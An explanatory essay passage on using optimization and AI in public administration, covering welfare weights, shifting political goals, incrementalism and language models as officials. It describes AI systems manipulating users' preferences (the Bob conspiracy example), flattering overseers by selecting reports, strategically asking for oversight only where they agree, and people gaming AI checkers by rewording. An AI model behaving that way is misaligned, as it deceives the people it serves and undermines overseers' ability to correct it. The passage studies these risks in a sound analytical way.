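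The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper defence of adding things up. In 1955 he assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. He assumed that society ranks gambles in the same way, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

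*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + constant

If society also prefers any option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the weights can all be positive. Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's because it starts from one fixed set of preferences and uses people's attitudes to gambles, which a simple ranking leaves out.

Harsanyi's theorem is a strong reason to expect a weighted sum of people's utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B, and Ben's is the reverse. With equal weights, the plans tie. Doubling Ben's numbers makes plan B win, even though they still describe the same preferences. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only once someone has compared how strongly Ana and Ben feel, and their choices alone can't settle that.

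People also dispute Harsanyi's assumptions. If two equally deserving people need the only place in a clinic, many would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to the first on the list. But with equal weights, the expected total utility is the same either way, so under Harsanyi's assumptions society must be indifferent between the two.

Others reject the sum and use a different social welfare function, which is any rule for scoring a society by how well its members are doing. For example, two people could have either 2 and 10 units of well-being or 5 each. The first outcome scores higher if we add up their well-being (12 to 10), but the second scores higher if we count only the worst-off person's (5 to 2). Economists can state both rules precisely, but choosing between them is a dispute about justice.

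A total can also improve at one person's expense without anyone intending it. Kloumann and Tygert make a related point using a statistical result by Willard James and Charles Stein. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated averages can lower the expected total squared error by pulling all the estimates towards a common value. They find it bizarre that data about one thing should improve estimates of another. But only the total improves, and the estimate for an unusual case can get worse. A ministry that estimated its districts' needs this way would do better overall but might badly underestimate the needs of the poorest district.

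### Weights from elected officials

A parliament could simply set the weight by law. For example, it could require the office to accept up to four days' delay to lower its error rate by a percentage point, and the optimizer could use that number to compare plans. The number would have no scientific basis, but laws don't need one, and voters can remove the people who chose it. This is a good solution for a single office with a few goals, particularly since any number between 2.5 and 10 days leads to the same plan.

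A parliament can unanimously demand "prompt and accurate" decisions because the phrase does not rank the two goals, whereas publishing *w* would show one group that it had lost, so politicians have reason to avoid it. Officials could instead try to infer the weight from past decisions. An office that chose B over A and C must have had a weight between 2.5 and 10. But if a second office in the same position chose C, its weight was above 10, and no single weight explains both choices. If the earlier choices came from the favouritism that Shalizi describes, an optimizer that learned from them would apply that favouritism more consistently.

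Kloumann and Tygert would rather have designers imitate the law, which mostly forbids particular things and reacts when something goes wrong. In their view, limits work better than a single objective when people are uncertain, disagree or act in bad faith. People can also accept the same limit for opposite reasons, so they don't have to agree on what is good. The minister who promised at most 19 days and 7.5 percent errors did something similar. Simon called this satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough on every count instead of seeking the best.

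Limits still involve trade-offs, though they are harder to see. The 19-day limit rules out B, which takes two days longer than D and makes three fewer errors in every hundred decisions. Shalizi explains that optimization can quantify these trade-offs. If a plan includes a cap on pollution, the cap's shadow price is how much more the economy could produce if the cap were slightly looser. A minister who sets the cap accepts that trade-off even without asking for the figure. Limits are probably most useful for things people would hardly ever trade away, such as the right to a hearing before being refused, and least useful for quantities like waiting time, where one day more or less matters little.

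### Tax policy designed by AI

Researchers who want to optimize government have been drawn to tax policy because governments already record incomes in numbers. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) describes a hypothetical country where nearly everyone agrees on reducing economic inequality. An AI system tries different taxes on the population, measures how people respond, and repeatedly adjusts the rates, exemptions and credits. Policymakers only have to choose its goal, the taxes it may change and the data it receives.

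Mökander and Schroeder concede that such a consensus is very unlikely. Even with one, choosing the goal is difficult. A common measure of inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income. Two households with incomes of 10 and 30 have a Gini index of 0.25. Giving both an income of 20 lowers it to 0, but so does cutting the richer household's income to 10 and discarding the other 20. A system that minimizes only the index could choose either, so Mökander and Schroeder would add a constraint, such as a rule that protects the worst-off. They also note that governments have better records of how much money people have than of what it does for their well-being, so a system built on those records will tend to equalize money.

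An optimizing system gives individual freedom no weight unless someone includes it in the goal or protects it with a constraint. The system continuously experiments on citizens, and it may learn to change what they want as well as what they do. A tool for achieving agreed goals would then also influence which goals people agree on.

The AI Economist is a simulation for designing tax policy without experimenting on real people. As Mökander and Schroeder describe it, simulated taxpayers and a simulated government adapt to each other through reinforcement learning. The resulting policies produced higher social welfare than standard ones, but the researchers first had to define social welfare. Their best-known definition multiplies equality by productivity. Under that rule, an economy with an equality of 0.5 and a productivity of 100 scores 50, while a more equal one with 0.65 and 80 scores 52.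 If the researchers had squared productivity before multiplying, the scores would be 5,000 and 4,160, and the richer economy would rank higher. The simulation can find good taxes under either rule, but it can't determine which rule to use.

Researchers at DeepMind tried to derive the objective from people's votes in a project called "Democratic AI", published in 2022. People played an online game in which they could keep their money or invest it in a common fund, and a system learned to share out the proceeds in a way that players would vote for. The rule it learned partly made up for unequal starting sums and penalized players who contributed little, and a majority preferred it to rules that people had designed. Nobody had to specify a weight for equality. But the players compared only two rules at a time, after experiencing both, in a game with small stakes. Votes among more rules could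 produce a circle in which every rule loses to another, which can't happen with only two. Majority voting also doesn't protect the people who are outvoted.

Mökander and Schroeder also see an advantage in this, because a government that wants to optimize its tax policy must write down its aims precisely, and citizens can then argue about them. Much of the existing tax system already favours some people over others, often through exemptions few voters have heard of.

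Combining conflicting goals would be hard even without AI. According to a review by Kun (2026), Recht argues in his later book, *The Irrational Decision* (2026), that problems that don't fit the mathematics of optimization should be left to moral values and to expertise that is hard to formalize, and that people should keep the power to change the rules. Kun's main criticism is that this has almost nothing to do with computers, since most of what Recht objects to is policy decisions that involve them only incidentally. This criticism seems right about the weights. An official comparing the four plans by hand would also need a value for *w*, though it is easier by hand to choose a plan without ever stating that value.

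## What happens when political goals change while the system is running?

The benefits office could score its four plans only after someone had decided how much weight to give errors. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* also starts by assuming that the planners' objective is given and "not to be argued with". But politicians constantly argue about objectives, and Farrell and Shalizi thought Donald Trump's aims might be harder to optimize for than good art because they are so "chaotic and changeable".

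Political aims can be changeable or chaotic, and these are different problems. A president's aims are changeable if he wants speed in March and accuracy in June. They are chaotic if he demands both on the same day and won't say which matters more, or if nobody can guess what he will want next. An optimizer can work with changeable aims because it can still rank the options at any moment, but contradictory demands give it no way to rank them.

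Serving a president is in one way easier than making good art, because officials can ask him whether he is satisfied. But he may change his mind from one week to the next, and a measure of what he wanted would then be out of date. Readers seldom reverse their opinion of a novel that quickly, so a decent measure of good art could work for years.

### Four kinds of change

Elections bring in leaders who want different things, which is much of the point of voting. If the old minister would accept two extra days of waiting to lower the error rate by a percentage point and the new one would accept 12, the office needs a new metric that gives errors more weight relative to waiting time. The office usually knows roughly when such a change might come.

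New facts can change a weight even if nobody's deeper aims have changed. Suppose the office learns that people it wrongly refuses often lose their homes. A minister who cared about claimants all along might then raise the weight on wrongful refusals from 2 to 12. The old weight was a poor estimate of what she wanted, and the office only has to correct it.

A leader may also reverse a decision without learning anything new. A single reversal is no harder to handle than a change of minister, but frequent reversals are harder because an order may lapse before the office carries it out, and officials can't always tell a new policy from a passing remark.

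Sometimes people find out what they want only by carrying out a policy. Suppose the office speeds up its decisions and then notices that many people with good claims give up after a first refusal. Nobody had thought to count them, so the objective has no weight for them that anyone could update. This may be common, since Farrell and Shalizi, following Herbert Simon, hold that officials at every level keep reformulating both their goals and their means. Of the four kinds of change, this one is the most serious for optimization, because someone has to notice the missing goal before anyone can include it in a search.

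### Late changes and reversals

Even a simple change of weight can make a plan's score much worse. The table gives each plan's score when the weight on errors is 2 and when it is 12. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the average if each weight applies half the time.

| Plan | Score if *w* = 2 | Score if *w* = 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **26** | 106 | 66 |
| B | 28 | 68 | **48** |
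| C | 36 | **66** | 51 |
| D | 32 | 102 | 67 |

When the weight on errors rises from 2 to 12, plan A goes from best to worst. It makes five more errors per hundred decisions than C. Those errors now count as 60 days of waiting, while A's faster decisions save only 20. By the minister's new standard, each month the office keeps using A is as bad as making that month's claimants wait 40 days longer than necessary.

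The office must also retrain its staff, rewrite its software and perhaps reopen old decisions. Suppose this is as bad as adding 120 days to the wait of one month's claimants. Moving from A to C is then better than staying at A only if the minister keeps the new weight for more than three months after the move.

If the weight switches between 2 and 12 every three months, and the office always takes three months to respond, it will run A whenever the minister wants C, and C whenever she wants A. Its average score will be 71, lower than if it had kept any one of the four plans throughout.

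B is only two days worse than the best plan at each weight. An office that could follow every order instantly would average 46, against 48 for B. With a changeover penalty of 120, following the orders would be worthwhile only if more than five years passed between reversals. Officials who serve an erratic minister should therefore choose B and leave it in place. An optimizer can find this answer if someone supplies the probability of each weight, but it can't account for an order about something outside the table, such as halving the staff.

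Some decisions are impractical to reverse. An agency that dismisses its experts can advertise their jobs again later, but many will have found other work, taking with them knowledge they never wrote down. A plan's score should include how hard it would be to reverse, but a government confident of its aims has little reason to measure this.

AI could shorten part of the delay. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers update the largest language models only at long intervals because training is expensive, but can re-estimate ad-matching models much more often. Developers can also change a language model's written instructions quickly. But the office would still have to retrain its staff, and these faster updates wouldn't bring back claimants who have given up.

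### Choosing ends and means together

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought administrators seldom had a complete objective to begin with. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. The official could list every value at stake, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one was worth giving up for another. He could then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing every public control. Or he could try to keep prices level, compromise a little for the sake of employment, and disregard most other values for the time being, without ranking the few he kept.

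Lindblom called these the root and branch methods. In the root method, an official settles his values before studying policies. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* summarizes the branch method as one in which choosing goals and analysing what to do are "closely intertwined". Suppose one policy would give 3 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment, and another 2 percent and 6 percent. An official may be able to choose between them without knowing how he would weigh inflation against unemployment in general. By choosing, he learns something about his priorities, and he can choose again after seeing the results.

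*Assessing incrementalism* describes this as making and remaking policy endlessly. It also reports Lindblom's argument that every important interest has a watchdog that will object if officials overlook it. The method suits changing goals well because each step commits the government to little, and the next comparison can include newly discovered aims. A computer could still search for good options at each step, provided people revised its objective between steps.

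The usual objection to small steps is that they can preserve a bad starting point. Suppose the benefits office uses plan A, the weight on errors is 5, and officials consider only changes that lower the error rate by one percentage point. The only such plan is D, which scores 53, worse than A's 50, so they stay with A. Plan B has a better score of 40, but they never consider it because it lowers the error rate by four points at once. In the linear problems that George Dantzig's simplex method solves step by step, a plan with no better neighbour is the best plan overall, but this isn't guaranteed for policies.

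Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* argues that critics such as Yehezkel Dror and Amitai Etzioni confused small steps with conservatism, because someone who prefers small changes can still make them quickly and in any direction. That is true, but it doesn't help the office, whose first small step makes matters worse. It would be better to try B in one town, which changes the method a lot but commits the office to little.

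*Lindblom's lament* also denies that small steps are inherently conservative. Lindblom later observed that governments consider an even narrower range of options than his theory predicts, and he blamed this on things like concentrated media ownership and social inequality. Inequality also weakens his argument about watchdogs, since people too ill to fill in a form are less likely than banks to have an effective lobby. The theory has been tested less than its fame suggests. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor says a vital part of Lindblom's work was often cited but never led to a vibrant research programme.

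### Goals the system can influence

In the cases so far, the goal changed for reasons unrelated to the AI system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system itself can change the goal. Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed reward rule. In the paper's model, the reward for an action also depends on a person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how that person judges the system, such as beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ.

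Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and would not want to even if he came to believe them. If he did come to believe them, however, he would want to see more. The first exposure earns −100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later one earns +100, because the converted Bob does. If doing nothing earns zero, the total after *n* exposures is

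−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

The system breaks even after two exposures and is 100 ahead after three, so a system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment and looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement pursue roughly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, and will convert him again if he recovers. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because it will already have influenced Bob to want more of the same. Following initial preferences can also lead a person into a life he dislikes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a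 poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system based on his first ambition would keep urging him on anyway.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Making the system plan less far ahead removes its reason to convert Bob but can encourage clickbait, because the system no longer counts the later loss of trust. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person that could arise would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the system then does nothing.

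These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often real systems would behave this way. They also show that the difficulty remains even when the designer knows exactly what each version of Bob wants. The mathematics doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. Carroll and colleagues note that pairing the same numbers with a different story can make the influence look desirable.

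They think the model would extend easily to a group's changing preferences. In government, a system trained to maximize a president's approval could learn to select reports that make him easier to please. An honest adviser also tries to change a president's mind, so officials would have to tell the two apart by whether the advice was true and complete, which approval doesn't measure. A system trained on claimants' satisfaction could likewise learn to lower their expectations.

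### What contracts leave open

People have long had to give instructions without knowing what they will want later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every situation, but hardly any contract does. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

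Some gaps in a contract are oversights. Others remain because drafting every clause would cost too much, or because no court could check whether a condition had been met. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose if they expect to know more later, since renegotiating then, or letting a court fill the gap, may serve them better than fixing an answer now. A government that expects to discover some of its aims along the way has the same reason to leave an agency's duties partly open.

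Gaps in a contract are tolerable because something outside it fills them. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because she expects to lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason. Adding a rule against breaking things would not be enough, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred.

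Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation, instead of giving it a fixed list of values. They outlined a research agenda but had no working system. Such an AI would help most with gaps in its instructions that nearly everyone would fill in the same way. Custom offers less guidance when a new president wants to break with it, and a system that learned from past reactions might resist a lawful change of policy.

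### Can the system keep asking?

Designers may not need to settle the goal at all. The system could treat it as unknown, act on its best estimate, and ask people when the answer might matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite theoretical work in which human input is valuable to a system that is uncertain about its reward, because the input improves the system's estimate.

Suppose the system in the benefits office assigns equal probability to weights of 2 and 12. It should choose B if it doesn't ask which weight is right. Asking lets it choose A or C as appropriate, which saves an average of two days per claim, so it should ask whenever doing so adds less than two days per claim. This approach handles new ministers and new facts well, provided that the answer is easy to carry out.

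Reversals are harder to handle, because the system has to decide how long an answer remains valid. Suppose the minister has said 2 on thirty occasions and now says 12. If the system treats all her answers as equally good evidence of one fixed weight, it will estimate (30 × 2 + 12)/31 ≈ 2.3 and keep using A. If it counts only the latest answer, it may reorganize the office because she misspoke. Aims that people discover by acting are harder still, since nobody can answer questions about them in advance. The system can try something small and ask afterwards, which is close to Lindblom's method.

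The system can also influence people's answers through how and when it asks questions. It would have less reason to abuse this influence if developers did not reward it for getting particular answers. Frequent questions don't prove good faith. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a strategic system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people and act without asking where it disagrees.

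Someone must also have the authority to answer the system's questions. In a benefits office, a legislature typically decides who is eligible, a minister sets priorities within the law, and courts settle disputes about what the law means. Staff and claimants will often be the first to notice a missing goal, but they can't adopt it on the government's behalf. The system would need rules for which questions to send to whom and what counts as an answer. For instance, a signed order might change the weight given to errors, but a remark in an interview would not.

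The right to answer is also worth little without the knowledge to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to get one's choice carried out). A minister who sees only the system's summary of four plans has formal authority but little real authority. She would need officials who can examine the cases independently and propose a fifth plan.

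Sometimes two authorities give conflicting orders. A president might order faster decisions while a court orders the office to give every claimant a hearing first. Asking them again won't resolve the conflict, so the office has to follow the constitution's rules about whose order prevails. If those rules are also in dispute, the office has no settled objective to give the optimizer.

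## Could an AI system work from instructions and judgement instead of a metric?

A minister gives her officials instructions rather than an objective function. The instructions are often quite loose, and she relies on the officials to fill the gaps sensibly. A language model can also take instructions in ordinary words. The benefits office could tell one to decide claims promptly, to take extra care before refusing anyone who might lose their home, and to pass unusual cases to a person. Nobody would have to state how many days of waiting are worth accepting to avoid an error. If the minister changed her mind, the office could rewrite the instructions the next day without retraining the model.

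This reply is strong because it accepts much of what critics of metrics say. People make good art and run decent offices without measuring either very well. A system that has learned from a great deal of human writing might pick up some of their judgement.

### The case for artificial officials

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, imagine what a government could do with AGI, which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. One of the two designs they sketch is a "single, vast, AGI system" that does all of an agency's work, running copies of itself in parallel and sharing information among them. It would avoid the limits Herbert Simon saw in human officials, who can consider only a few options and have little time for each.

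The other design keeps the offices and ranks of an ordinary bureaucracy but puts an AI agent in each post. It addresses problems the sociologist Max Weber identified in modern administration, such as the growing volume of work and the need for impartial, predictable decisions. The agents would weigh trade-offs case by case, without emotion, and treat similar cases alike.

Bullock and colleagues' best example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid American workers. The tax agency audits claimants at a high rate, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. They attribute this partly to software that opens audits automatically and targets these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. This prediction is plausible, and it shows that AI judgement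 would sometimes replace a crude rule rather than a wise official.

They also describe a function in Tesla's driving software that let the car roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Drivers do this all the time and the police mostly tolerate it, but in 2022 the American road safety regulator enforced the rule as written and had Tesla recall the software update. An office that asks an AI system to use its judgement will have to decide whether the system should follow rules as written or as people usually apply them.

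*Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) focuses on how orders get carried out. In a large company, a chief executive's order passes through layers of managers, some of whom misunderstand it, ignore it or comply half-heartedly. If each of four layers carried out 90 percent of what it was told, about 66 percent of the original order would be carried out. Ball expects leaders to be able to command thousands or millions of AI agents directly, which would remove much of this loss. He suggests this may make the "unitary executive", the theory that the American president has complete control over the executive branch, more achievable than anyone had imagined.

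Ball doubts that agents will be perfectly reliable, and says even 99 percent reliability is "in a different galaxy" from complete success. At that rate, an office that decides 100,000 claims a year would still get 1,000 wrong. His argument also covers only how accurately orders reach the agents. If the minister demands faster and more accurate decisions, a million agents can receive her exact words and still lack guidance on what to do when speed and accuracy conflict.

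### Three places for a number

Written instructions replace a metric in only one of the three places where an AI system might depend on one.

| Where the number enters | What it does | Do written instructions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model responds to any instruction | No |
| Giving the task | States what the system should aim for | Yes, but the system still has to make trade-offs |
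| Checking the result | Shows whether the system did what people wanted | Only if people judge the cases themselves |

The judgement a model applies to a claim comes from training, which needs a number to raise or lower. Ball explains how developers extend reinforcement learning to office work. If a model can sometimes do a task, they can improve it by rewarding its successes. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. For a memo or a legal brief, developers can have another model grade the work, and Ball expects slower but real progress there. But the grader is a proxy, and AI judges of creative writing have sometimes done no better than chance.

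Instructions remove the explicit number from the task, which helps because the office can mention homelessness, illness and confusing forms without first finding a way to count them. But the system still has to choose, and its choices imply a weight on errors, which is the number of days of delay it will accept to lower the chance of an error by one percentage point. If it orders an extra check that takes six days and lowers that chance by two points, its weight is at least 3. If it refuses another six-day check that would lower the chance by only one point, its weight is at most 6. Any weight in that range favours plan B of the four plans the office considered earlier.

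If someone adds "avoid needless delay" to the instructions and the system stops ordering the first check, the weight has dropped below 3, even though nobody discussed a number. If the system's choices fit no single weight, it is treating similar claimants differently. The office can find out what weight the system uses, if any, by testing it on invented claims before it decides real ones. The minister can then say whether she likes the result. She will still find it hard to compare incommensurable goals, but she can see which choice the system is making for her.

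### Is a language model an optimizer?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi reply that a trained language model is not itself an optimizer. If they are right, it is a mistake to expect a model to find the best balance between speed and accuracy just because someone asks it to.

Proxies fail worst when a system searches very hard for a high score. A model that only produces a reasonable answer to an instruction isn't doing that, so it may be less likely to sacrifice everything the instruction leaves out. It could still do good work, just as a civil servant can be good at the job without being an optimizer.

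*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Farrell and Shalizi cite in the same passage, claims more narrowly that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers. Developers now give leading models a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the claim doesn't settle how the finished models behave. The paper adds that, of all possible systems that move from state to state, as a model does when it adds to a text, only a vanishingly small share optimize a fixed goal. That is a reason to expect optimization to take effort, but it doesn't show that the effort will fail, since developers don't pick systems at random.

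In one experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer. The models had to reach the lowest point of a mathematical bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others, by predicting one step at a time. As the models got larger, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently. This is a toy problem with one known goal, but it suggests that knowing the aim and pursuing it consistently are separate abilities.

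A model can also write a short program to do the calculation, which compares the four plans exactly for a given weight. The model is then following instructions and using an optimizer as a tool, but someone still has to supply the weight.

### Steady errors and erratic ones

Farrell and Shalizi's next objection is that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, in ways that larger models will not readily cure. Hägele and colleagues give this phrase an exact meaning by dividing a system's error into two parts:

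error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a claimant should receive $100 a week, and the office runs each of four systems on the claim many times. Where the table lists two awards, the system produces each half the time.

| Awards | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
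|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| $80 or $120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| $70 or $110 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |
| $95 or $105 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

The last system is easily the best, although all of its error is incoherent. High incoherence means that a system's mistakes are erratic, however few it makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared answers to the same question. The longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

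The effect of size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Farrell and Shalizi are therefore right that size alone may not remove the inconsistency, but larger models were still better to use.

Repetition helps more. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. For the system that awards $70 or $110, averaging four runs cuts the variance from 400 to 100 and the total error from 500 to 200. Averaging 16 runs cuts the total error to 125, of which 100 comes from bias.

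Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. But many government decisions begin with someone reading a file, and an office can have a model read the same file 16 times before it sends a letter. If the runs disagree, a person can take over. Erratic errors are therefore less of a problem in deciding claims than in running a long operation where each step changes the next. Officials' decisions are inconsistent too, and Bullock and colleagues count this among the faults that AI agents could reduce.

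These tests used models from 2025. The newest models are more capable and may well make fewer errors, but the study can't show whether their remaining errors are steady or erratic.

*The Hot Mess of AI* used tasks with clear right answers, so a badly chosen training objective was not a serious problem. Where developers train towards the wrong thing, the paper expects that mismatch to become the main source of error as models improve, because better training can reduce the other errors but not that one. An agency has this problem if it wants good judgement about hardship but gets a model trained on a proxy, such as a grader's opinion of memos.

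### The case nobody expected

Administrators also have to deal with people whose circumstances don't fit the policy. Farrell and Shalizi quote a 2019 paper by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compared algorithms with "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who apply a policy to individual people. An official who meets a marginal case uses it to refine their understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training and may do so with great confidence.

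Farrell and Shalizi extend this to language models because developers train all such statistical models to do well on average. Suppose 100 claims in 10,000 are highly unusual. One model gets 98 percent of the ordinary claims right and none of the unusual ones, or 9,702 in total. Another gets 96 percent of the ordinary claims and 90 of the unusual ones right, or 9,594 in total. Training that counts correct decisions will favour the first model, even though it gets every unusual claim wrong.

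The objection is weaker against a language model than against the algorithms Alkhatib and Bernstein had in mind. Unlike a program that sorts claims by age and income, a language model can use a letter explaining that a flood destroyed the claimant's papers. Its instructions may also state the policy's purpose. Bullock and colleagues conceded in 2025 that models sometimes handled novel situations poorly, but expected more general systems to do better. The direction of progress supports that expectation, although part of their reasoning is circular, since they define AGI as at least as good as skilled people and then infer that it would respond to change at least as well.

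The official's learning is harder to replace. A model's parameters normally stay the same after it decides a claim, so someone has to notice that the flood case matters and add it to the instructions. The model's output may not show that the case was unusual. Conformal prediction methods replace a single answer with every answer that fits the pattern of earlier cases. A long list signals uncertainty, and the office can send those claims to a person. But these methods rely on new cases resembling old ones, so they are least dependable for new kinds of cases.

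The same weakness affects what a government hears from the public. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at grouping thousands of public comments into themes but poor at picking out the rare comment that raises a new problem. One comment saying that claimants are giving up after a first refusal may be worth more than a thousand about waiting times, but a summary of the main themes would probably leave it out.

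### Writing for the machine

Replacing a numerical target with an AI system's verdict also changes how people can cheat. Chinese officials have manipulated growth figures because their superiors judge them by those figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect the manipulation to continue if superiors turn to reports written by a language model. Local officials can have their staff write internal documents that make the officials look good, and the model will draw on those documents without anyone having to alter a statistic.

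A verdict in words can become a target just as a number can. Farrell and Shalizi mention a senior Pentagon official who wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. The strategy contains no metric, but an employee whose proposal fails could treat the checker's approval as one, rewording the proposal and trying again. If each version has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass, without any improvement in the proposal. Inconsistent verdicts make this easier, and so does a second AI system that can write the new versions.

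The Pentagon could limit this by recording every attempt, or by having a person compare the first version with the one that passed. It could not rely on the system to replace a good manager's leniency or suspicion, because the system may have no memory of the nine earlier attempts.

Such tricks are more valuable when agencies share a model, because a phrase that sways the model works wherever agencies use it, rather than in a single official's office. Bullock and colleagues warn that if many agencies build on the same underlying model, one fault could cause harm on a large scale, too fast for local oversight.

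### How would anyone know it was working?

Farrell and Shalizi also object that nobody has a general way to measure how well a language model balances several goals. But a benefits office can still test a model on its own claims by having experienced officials judge a sample without seeing the model's answers, then comparing the two sets of judgements. This works only where the officials largely agree with one another. Where they disagree, they couldn't test a new human recruit either, so the objection applies to human officials as well as artificial ones.

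Good test results can be weak evidence of how well an AI system will do the actual work. Green (2025) notes in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a model that passes the exam may not be as useful as a person with the same score. He also describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that was meant to help social workers decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The workers cared most about whether a child was in immediate danger, but the algorithm predicted safety over two years. They didn't find it helpful and often ignored it.

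That failure supports using written instructions. An agency could tell a language model to look for immediate danger, which is much easier than building a new prediction tool. But the agency would then have to check whether the model detected danger correctly, and the records it would need are incomplete because nobody investigates every family.

An agency may also fail to act on a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues cite an evaluation of a fraud detection system in which the model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department then followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. The case supports Narayanan's argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens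 to people, so one has to judge it within the organization that uses it.

Green argues that people are bad at approving or rejecting each of a system's recommendations, the safeguard role that Bullock and colleagues often give to human administrators. They struggle to tell good advice from bad and tend to trust the system too much, and explanations can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. American police have arrested Black men based on clearly mistaken face recognition matches. One man spent ten days in jail and waited almost a year for prosecutors to drop the charges.

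A reviewer can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 9,600 correct decisions, creating 96 new errors. The total falls to 296 if the reviewer corrects half of the original errors, but rises to 416 if the reviewer corrects only a fifth. To find out whether the reviewer is reducing errors, the office has to check the reviewer's decisions as well.

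AI assistance can still help people do their work. Bullock and colleagues report a field experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those using AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks on average than a comparison group, and the quality of their work was over 40 percent higher. On tasks beyond the system's abilities, however, using AI could worsen their performance. The quality result also depended on someone grading the work, and it may not carry over to welfare decisions. A benefits office could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning claims to officials with and without assistance, then comparing waiting times, successful appeals and how many eligible people gave up. These measures would be incomplete too, but the office could use them to judge the system without training it to optimize them.

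### Orders that nobody resists

Bullock and colleagues see both promise and danger in agents that understand and obey instructions perfectly. Earlier scholars listed ways that government AI could do serious harm, and Bullock and colleagues expect three of them to persist with AGI: goals that conflict with the agency's own, decisions that nobody can inspect, and control concentrated among very few people. These dangers mainly concern who gives the orders and who can examine the results. The earlier list also included a bias towards quantification, which they leave out, presumably because they expect AGI to handle what can't be counted.

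The loss of fidelity that Ball expects agents to reduce is partly a safeguard. Farrell and Shalizi note that junior officials may know local circumstances that their superiors don't, so letting them adapt orders can give better results. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that the people who carry out a president's orders today sometimes resist unlawful or unpopular ones because their incentives differ from the president's, and that American checks and balances developed around this fact.

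An agency could instruct its AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and a well-trained model might do so more reliably than a frightened clerk. But if the president can rewrite the instructions as easily as the minister changed hers on Tuesday, he can remove the instruction to refuse. The agency would need a rule about who may change which instructions, and people outside the president's control to enforce it.
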